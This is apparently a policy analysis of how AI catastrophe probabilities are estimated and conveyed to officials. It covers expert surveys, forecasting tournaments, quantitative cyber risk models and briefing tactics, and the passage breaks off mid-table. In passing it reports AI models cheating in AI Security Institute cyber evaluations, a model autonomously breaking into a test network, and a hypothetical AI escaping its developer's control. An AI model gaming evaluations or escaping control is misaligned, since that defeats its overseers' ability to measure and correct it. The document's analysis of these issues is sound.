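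A hurried reader might report a 50% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035. But that figure assumes the disaster happens at all. Multiplying it by the experts' 62% gives about 31% by 2035, and the same calculation gives about 15% by 2031. (Medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly, so these are rough.)

Another question concerned a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains an assistant to human workers, and at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

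Neither the 10% nor the 2% is an overall estimate, which would also require the probability of each scenario. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and equally likely, the overall chance would be 6%. If rapid progress had only a one in ten chance, the overall chance would be 2.8%. An advocate who quoted the 10% and a sceptic who quoted the 2% would both be quoting the survey correctly.

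The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in earlier LEAP forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe a question. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of one question, which had asked people to predict other people's judgments, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

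*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds in late 2025. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each level was over the five years to late 2030. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the highest-rated risks.

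| Risk | Current practices continue (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the average opinion of such experts, not how widely opinions ranged or how high or low the real risk could be. Because the categories overlap, adding up the rows could count the same disaster several times. The last column doesn't estimate the effect of any particular law, since the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence and each expert may have imagined different ones.

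The meaning of "catastrophic" is the easiest part of the estimate to lose. The term covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harms such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* says that experts who expected several types of harm had to use the highest severity level that any one type reached. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". It gave the period as "the next five years", although by July 2026 only a little over four of the five years remained.

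The Delphi figures are high compared with LEAP's. The experts in the Delphi study gave a single type of risk a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe by late 2030. LEAP's experts implied about 15% by 2031 for an event that needed just 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. The less tangible harms, which LEAP's question left out, may explain part of the gap. The choice of average may explain another part, since the Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%.

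How survey participants are recruited may also affect the estimates. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves, and acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried about AI. They say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened on the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. The two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

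Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

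LEAP's forecasts may have the same bias, so a minister might give more weight to its figures for rapid progress. But forecasters who misjudge the speed of AI may still be right about how dangerous fast progress would be. The tournament's results don't show whether they are, because participants' accuracy on the settled questions had no clear relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

### Six steps to a risk model

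Risk models are meant to show how an estimate was reached. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, can illustrate the method.

In the first step, the modellers choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The lists they suggest for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they select a few that represent the rest.

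The second step divides each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of the attack. If criminals have a 40% chance of getting into a network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it and then a 25% chance of locking the files, an attempt succeeds 5% of the time.

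Third, the modellers estimate these factors for attackers who don't use AI, drawing on past incidents and a specialist's review. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

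For the fourth step, they measure what AI can do, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Fifth, they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, a low and a high value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

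If the experts raise the figures to 120 groups, 15 attempts, an 8% success rate and $250,000 per success, the expected damage rises to $36 million. That is 3.6 times the earlier total, although no factor rose by more than 60%. Errors compound in the same way, so overstating all four factors by 25% would make the total about 2.4 times the correct figure.

The last step carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts and values. The output is a range of possible annual losses, which a translator could use to report, for instance, the chance that losses exceed $50 million.

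A minister who doubts the result can ask which factor produced it, which she can't do with a survey median. But the method gives no total for all AI risk, because it covers only the chosen scenarios. It probably underestimates losses when a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

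*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the parts of five experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

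When the team compared human and language-model estimates for the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the figures are multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the model's.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, the language model's estimates implied that AI would reduce it, partly because clumsy tools might hinder skilled criminals and spies. Murray and colleagues think part of this reduction is an error. The language model often gave a narrower range for attackers with AI than for those without it, which removed the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

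They call the results illustrative and "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". A translator who puts one of these figures in a briefing has to include that warning, and should also state which AI systems the figure is based on, because the "state of the art" in these models dates from October 2025.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a government that restricts people's freedom should justify it to them with more than a number. As an example, they say that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting on it.

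Forecasters often justify a probability by pointing to a set of similar cases, called a reference class. For example, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but these reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

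A tested theory can support a risk estimate when there are no similar past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but scientists can use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory connecting progress in AI to extinction.

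That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Discussion doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

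Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't settle who is right, because scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports a probability below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, this worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.0001, which is far too small to notice amid the variation in scores on ordinary questions. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she is worse.

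They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it. Officials may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

Their objection doesn't apply to forecasts of AI capabilities or economic effects, which people can score. To address extinction risk, they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

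### Replies to the argument

A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. But that is a political principle, and someone who thinks a government's first duty is to prevent disasters could put the burden on those who oppose restrictions.

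An official who refuses to put a number on a risk still judges how likely it is. If she calls it "negligible," she has estimated it with a word that other people will interpret differently. If she then turns down a precaution because the risk doesn't justify it, she is acting as if the probability were below the level at which she would take that precaution.

A wide range of estimates can also be enough for some decisions. Suppose a cheap safety test is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, and a ban is worthwhile only if it is above 30%. Every figure quoted above from the tournament and the later project would justify the test but not the ban. The disagreement matters only for policies whose thresholds fall within the range of the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the true risk may be lower than all the estimates, and the surveys don't rule this out.

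Their trillion forecasts are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions covering the whole range of probabilities. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both in much the same way. Roughly a thousand questions with true probabilities spread between 0 and 1% would then be enough for the better forecaster to score higher about 95% of the time. That is feasible, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the missing reference class, because someone who is good at judging the chance of a dam failure may not be good at judging AI risk.

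In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were further off about AI. These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who must use extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'. But the tournament also found no link between accuracy and views on long-term risk, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

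Their argument is convincing against using a single extinction probability to justify an expensive policy. It is much less convincing against a ransomware model, because ransomware attacks happen every day and insurers, police and security companies keep records of them.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die as an example. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because you can rule out only the two blank sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might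 say 1/3, the share of the sides you have seen that have a star.

To apply this to AI, an analyst divides a total weight of 1 into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and a remainder that supports neither (I, for ignorance). Then

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

If the weights are 0.1 for, 0.3 against and 0.6 uncommitted, belief is 0.1 and plausibility is 0.7. Lohn converts the weights to a single probability by ignoring the uncommitted part, which gives C/(C + N) = 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Very different states of knowledge can produce the same 25%:

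| Evidence for | Evidence against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

An official who hears only "25%" can't tell which row applies. In the top row, the analyst thinks there is nothing more to learn, while in the bottom row almost everything is still unknown. Intelligence agencies similarly report confidence separately from likelihood, but they express confidence in words.

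When the weights come from a single source, a minister can treat belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest probabilities the evidence allows. In the middle row, she should act if her threshold is 5% and shouldn't if it is 80%. If it is 30%, the evidence doesn't settle whether she should act, and she might fund more research or choose a measure she can reverse.

This reading can fail when analysts combine conflicting sources. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief is uncommitted and they reasoned independently, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32. If the rest is belief that no catastrophe will happen, the combined figure is only 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule for combining them. The published surveys didn't ask experts how much of their belief was uncommitted, so a translator can't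 work it out afterwards.

Lohn admits that the weights are guesses, as probabilities are, and that the rules for combining them can give strange results. The weights are also hard to check. A belief of 0.1 with a plausibility of 0.7 fits almost any outcome, so an analyst who leaves most of the weight uncommitted can hardly be wrong. "70% plausible" also sounds like a forecast of 70%, so an advocate could use it to alarm people.

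He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. A translator can ask an expert both questions about the evidence before writing the briefing, without ever mentioning belief or plausibility.

### What a translator can honestly claim

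How much a translator can claim depends largely on whether anyone will be able to check the estimate in time for it to matter.

| Estimate | When people can check it | What a translator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | When the FBI publishes the figure | What the panel expects, and how accurate its earlier forecasts were |
| A major government restricting the release of an AI system by 2030 | By the end of 2030 | The same, with the exact definition of a restriction |
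| A catastrophe from one type of AI risk by late 2030 | Partly, by late 2030 | The average opinion of a particular group of experts |
| The deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | Too late for today's officials | Who believes what, why, and how far they disagree |

The cybercrime forecasts come from LEAP. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $35 billion in 2028 with slow AI progress and $50 billion with rapid progress. A translator can present these as forecasts that can soon be checked, but she shouldn't call them losses caused by AI, because they include every kind of online crime that victims report. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model implies that each criminal group will attempt many more attacks once AI can solve all the tasks in a particular benchmark. This prediction could also be checked, because companies that monitor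 such attacks should be able to see the increase.

Even when a forecast can be checked against events, readers need to know how it defines the outcome. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A minister who had heard only that there was "a 50% chance of governments restricting AI" would reasonably think the predicted event had already happened.

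The Delphi estimates will be only partly checkable in 2030, because people can count deaths and dollars but may not agree on whether democracy has collapsed. Five years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence about who was right. Someone who gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe put the chance of that outcome at 78.5%, while a sceptic who said 1% put it at 99%, so it would favour the sceptic by only about 1.26 to 1.

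For estimates that extend to 2100, an intermediary can report that the median expert on one panel put the risk at 10% if progress is rapid, that other groups give much lower figures, and that nobody has found a way to tell which group is right. It would be dishonest to say simply that the risk is 10%, or that forecasters with good records have confirmed that figure.

An intermediary can also ask forecasters what would change their minds. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called conditional trees for generating useful questions about advanced AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the long-term risk at 5%, but would raise it to 20% if an AI system escaped its developer's control before 2030 and lower it to 2% if none did. (These figures are consistent if the forecaster gives such an escape a one-in-six chance.) Nobody can check the 5% itself, but people can see whether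 an escape happens and whether the forecaster then changes the estimate as promised.

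## Conveying AI risk estimates to officials

Most people who brief officials about AI risk summarise research, test what AI systems can do, describe possible futures or use standard phrases rather than give a probability. Officials need to know who paid for a briefing, because some intermediaries want a particular law passed.

### Who briefs officials

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the broadest summary of the research. It describes the evidence for each risk and where researchers disagree, but gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It notes that the companies that build, host and use AI systems share so little information that it is hard to tell which risks are most likely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinated the interim version of the first report, published in May 2024, according to the institute's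 *Updates on AISI's work*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) specialises in testing AI systems and studied more than 30 leading ones in about two years. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its results typically describe what a system can do, such as break into a simulated network, but don't include the probability that someone will use the system that way.

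The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly called INFER, gives probabilities. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. *How INFER enhances the connection between hard science and policy* (Tolchard, 2023) gives the example of a 5% chance of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine within 100 days. Staff first break a broad issue into factors that officials can watch. For American competitiveness in AI, these included academic research, skilled workers and technological innovation.

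Tolchard argues that officials may ignore an unlikely disaster if nobody attaches a number to it. As evidence that the forecasts are accurate, he cites successes such as a forecast of over 90% that Japan would join American restrictions on chip exports to China, but a few successes can't show that the forecasts are calibrated. The initiative also rewards explanation. In a student contest that it ran with Metaculus, which paid the prizes, the largest prize for accuracy was $927, while the largest for explaining what might drive an outcome was $1,600, according to RAND.

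Two American programmes, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, place fellows with technical training in congressional offices. Philanthropic donors pay for much of this, and Horizon's have included Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety research. Fellows know which votes are coming and can answer questions as they arise. But their memos are private, so outsiders can't tell how often the memos contain probabilities or how closely they follow the donors' views.

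The Federation of American Scientists wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a short briefing book for policymakers, as part of a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The book gives no probabilities. It describes three outlooks, in which AI is mostly hype, a powerful but "normal" technology that spreads over decades, or a path to superintelligence. It explains how people with each outlook would see the same cyber threat. It also suggests questions for anyone proposing a policy, such as what evidence would change their mind and whether that evidence will arrive in time.

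These outlooks make the disagreement easy to see. But the book doesn't estimate how likely each is to be right, so an official can adopt whichever suits her.

In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute also signed an openly partisan letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards. In it, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers describe "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", citing the summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. A senator can't tell from the letter whether "plausibly" means 1% or 30%.

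### How Britain's cyber agency applied the yardstick

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has applied the Probability Yardstick to AI since January 2024. That month, it judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The table shows some judgments from that report's May 2025 successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

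| Judgment | Phrase | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
| AI tools will give more states and groups the ability to break into systems | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
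| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Up to 5% |

The NCSC used the probability phrases consistently. If universal access to AI defences has at most a 5% chance, a divide between well-protected and poorly protected systems has at least a 95% chance, and the NCSC calls that divide "almost certain".

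Most of the judgments would be hard to score, though. Five of the six key judgments contain "almost certainly", and they mainly concern the direction of change. Almost any increase in effectiveness would make the first row of the table true. The judgment about automated attacks is more surprising and easier to test, but it appears only in the body of the assessment. A minister who read just the key judgments would not have learned of this roughly 30% chance.

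Even that judgment is imprecise, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, and the NCSC doesn't define an "advanced" attack. The next sentence omits the uncertainty and states that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". The assessment also gives no confidence ratings, although British analysts have a scale for them.

The phrases changed further as other people repeated them. The meaning changed little when Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, dropped "almost certainly" and said AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. Tech Monitor's report of his speech made a larger change. The NCSC had judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses, but Tech Monitor wrote "likely", which means 55–75% on the yardstick.

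*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of the agency's own press release, *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline omits the 10–20% chance that no such attack happens and refers to several attacks instead of one.

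Readers may also see a trend where there isn't one. In June, the NCSC's chief had called it "likely" that attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The "highly likely" in November described a different event, so someone who remembered only the two phrases might wrongly think the risk had risen.

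### One estimate in three formats

Suppose a panel puts the chance of a major AI-enabled attack on a country at 6% a year. An intermediary could convey this estimate accurately in several ways.

| Format | What the official reads | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One year, in words | "A major attack in the next year is very unlikely" | How much staff time this threat should get this year |
| Ten years, in words | "There is a roughly even chance of a major attack in the next ten years" | Whether to design equipment that will last ten years to withstand one |
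| Action threshold | "The yearly risk is above 2%, the level at which backup controls are worth their cost" | Whether to pay for those controls |

The panel's estimate of a 6% chance of a major attack each year is "very unlikely" on the American scale in Directive 203, where that phrase covers 5–20%. If the risk is constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. That is just inside the range for "roughly even chance", which starts at 45%. If the panel had said 5.5% a year, the ten-year figure would be 43% and the phrase would be "unlikely".

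The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose the panel thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 11% a year. The chance for next year is still 6%. But the ten-year chance is about 10% in the first case and 69% in the second, for an average of 39%, and the official would again read "unlikely".

If backup controls cost $20 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of damage in a major attack, the threshold is 2%, the cost divided by the loss. At an annual risk of 6%, the controls would prevent an average of $60 million of damage a year, so they are worth buying. Only this format answers a question about spending, but it doesn't show the size of the risk, because an official would read that the controls are worth buying whether the risk was 3% or 60%.

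An official or adviser with an agenda can choose among these formats without lying. A finance minister who wants to postpone the spending can quote "very unlikely", an agency that wants a ten-year programme can quote "a roughly even chance", and the company that sells the controls can quote the threshold. Someone could also compare the ten-year figure of 46% with the 2% threshold, which would make the risk look 23 times the threshold when the yearly figure is only three times the threshold.

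An office can limit this by choosing the period and format before anyone sees the estimate, and using them for every risk of the same kind. If officials find "6% a year" hard to picture, the office can compare it with coin tosses, as *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* suggests. A 6% chance is about the chance of getting four heads in a row.

### Demonstrations instead of probabilities

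A translator can also show officials what an AI system does. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) described tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had put it through a security review and left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

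Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about that network. If the true success rate were 78%, twelve straight successes would happen only about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably higher. This evidence is more direct than that behind any expert survey's figures, and AISI could repeat the test for anyone who doubted it.

In AISI's test, the model's safeguards were switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even a perfect test would measure only one factor in a risk model, the chance that an attempt succeeds. An official who wants to know whether the yearly risk is above 2% also needs estimates of how many people will try, how often, and how much damage they will do.

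Reports of a demonstration can also exaggerate it. The headlines *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) both give the time of the fastest run. According to AISI's blog post on the tests, the median run cost $168, more than three times as much as the fastest.

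The result quickly became advice. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organisations that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus" for all of them, and Constantin reports that they should reassess their resilience now. To calculate the change in its risk, an organisation would need to know the earlier and current probabilities.

The tests don't show whether the NCSC was wrong in 2025 to call fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely". Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, and a break-in on a simulated network may not count as the "development" of such attacks. A precise definition in 2025 would have let people score the judgment now.

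Demonstrations can also draw attention away from more common dangers. A week before AISI published its results, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An official who had seen only the Zero Energy result might pay for elaborate defences, even though installing overdue software updates would stop many current attacks.

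A failed demonstration is weaker evidence than a successful one. The AI Security Institute has found that models solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, so a model that fails today may succeed with more. It has also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can make a success misleading.

The most useful demonstration may be one on the official's own systems. In Project DROMOS, British government staff used AI to look for weaknesses in official networks. They had planned a four-week pilot but extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", Martin reports. The critical issues clearly needed fixing, even without a probability estimate.

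### How officials respond to AI risk information

There is little direct evidence on what persuades officials about AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of published reports from US state AI committees, notes that little is known about the factors policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. The study compares the risks the committees discussed with a catalogue of risks drawn from research, and recommends clearer terminology. Committee reports show what members were willing to publish, but not which briefing changed their minds.

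No experiment seems to have tested different formats for an AI risk estimate on officials. The closest is the hostage-rescue study by Friedman and colleagues, in which percentages made national security officials more cautious than words did. Researchers could run a similar experiment with the 6% estimate by randomly giving each official one of the three formats and asking whether they would fund the backup controls. A week later, the researchers could ask the officials to recall the yearly probability.

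Events in Britain show that a government will act on warnings without probabilities. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries warned that AI would transform cyber operations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September nobody had seen a rise in attacks on that scale. In November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

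The warnings may not have caused the spending. Software companies were fixing record numbers of flaws, and Project DROMOS had found problems in the government's own networks. The NCSC had also been asking for action on insecure technology since 2025.

In September, a senior NCSC official argued that AI was helping attackers more than defenders. In November, the agency said in its annual report that it expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they control their own systems. Both may be right, since the official was describing the present and the agency was describing what defenders could achieve with enough investment. But if a minister heard only one of these judgments, their impression would depend heavily on which one it was.

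US legislators became more active after a summer in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that politicians moved from vague statements to detailed bills within a few months. This timing suggests that these incidents influenced legislators more than risk estimates did. However, midterm elections also took place in November, and many voters were worried about AI.

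Hearings in the week of those bills focused mostly on claims that Nvidia's chips had reached China through another company, and members of both parties attacked the chipmaker's head over them. Such hearings show what legislators want the public to see them doing, which may differ from what persuades them in private.

### Tactics for officials with set agendas

When an official has already decided what she wants, a translator can often get her to use an estimate. A useful test for telling persuasion from manipulation is whether the tactic would still work if the official knew why the translator chose it. The Crawford–Sobel model supports this test because in it, an official can learn something from a biased adviser as long as she can allow for the bias.

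An intermediary can tie the estimate to a choice the official already faces. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief, did this in November when he argued that AI was dangerous because organisations had tolerated old weaknesses for too long. This made AI a reason to update software and replace ageing systems, which are decisions every organisation already makes. The experience of the American cities suggests that the approach works, since they were far more likely to improve a letter they already sent than to start a new one.

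A critic could argue that the NCSC already wanted these changes and had found a frightening new argument for them. The intermediary also chooses which decision to link the estimate to, so the official may never hear about other decisions it could inform. An intermediary can answer much of this objection by naming the alternatives and saying whether she would recommend the same measure if the AI risk were zero.

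**Offering a cheap or conditional measure.** If the controls are worth paying for once the risk reaches 2%, an official who thinks the risk is 3% rather than the panel's 6% should still pay for them, so the official and the panel don't have to agree on the estimate. FAS similarly recommends policies that would work under all three of its outlooks, such as better crisis response.

The staff and suppliers of a small programme may lobby for a bigger one, which the translator may have intended from the start. Several cheap measures can also cost too much in total. Ten measures at $20 million a year each cost $200 million a year, and if each would prevent the same $1 billion loss, only one is worth buying. An honest proposal would therefore include an end date, what the translator plans to request next, and the effect of the measures already in place.

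FAS advises governments to track a few indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own, and to tie them to decision points. A sceptical minister might agree in advance to fund backup controls if a publicly available model breaks into a well-defended test network in half its attempts. She would spend nothing unless a model met that threshold, and the agreement would make it harder for her to change her standards later.

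Models may reach a trigger sooner than officials expect. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. A trigger set at eight times the current length is three doublings away, which would take 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second.

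This makes triggers easy to rig. A developer or tester who has seen unreleased results could propose one that is about to be met, while an opponent could propose one that never will be. The minister should ask what unpublished results the proposer has seen, and have someone else run the test. She also needs to define the measure carefully. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a commentator who spoke of "capabilities in cyber offence" doubling every four months, but the institute's estimate was for the length of tasks in a narrow set of tests.

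**Finding a champion.** A senior official who asks for an estimate gives everyone below them a reason to take it seriously. But that support can be lost if the champion withdraws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, in July 2026. His Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, has since revised it, and he is not formally a backer of the new version.

Translators tend to choose a champion who already agrees with them, and may then supply only the estimates that help their case. Companies can be similarly selective when they draft laws. Anthropic circulated its own bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the bill as weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and likely to make it harder to stop a dangerous release. A busy office might adopt such a text without noticing what it leaves out.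 Disclosing who wrote and paid for a briefing helps, and so does sending the same briefing to the champion's opponents, who will look for what is missing.

### What the American bills would require

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a steady demand for risk assessments. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on Hashim and colleagues and, for the July version of the FRONTIER Act, on Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

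| Bill | Risk assessment | Who evaluates the models |
|---|---|---|
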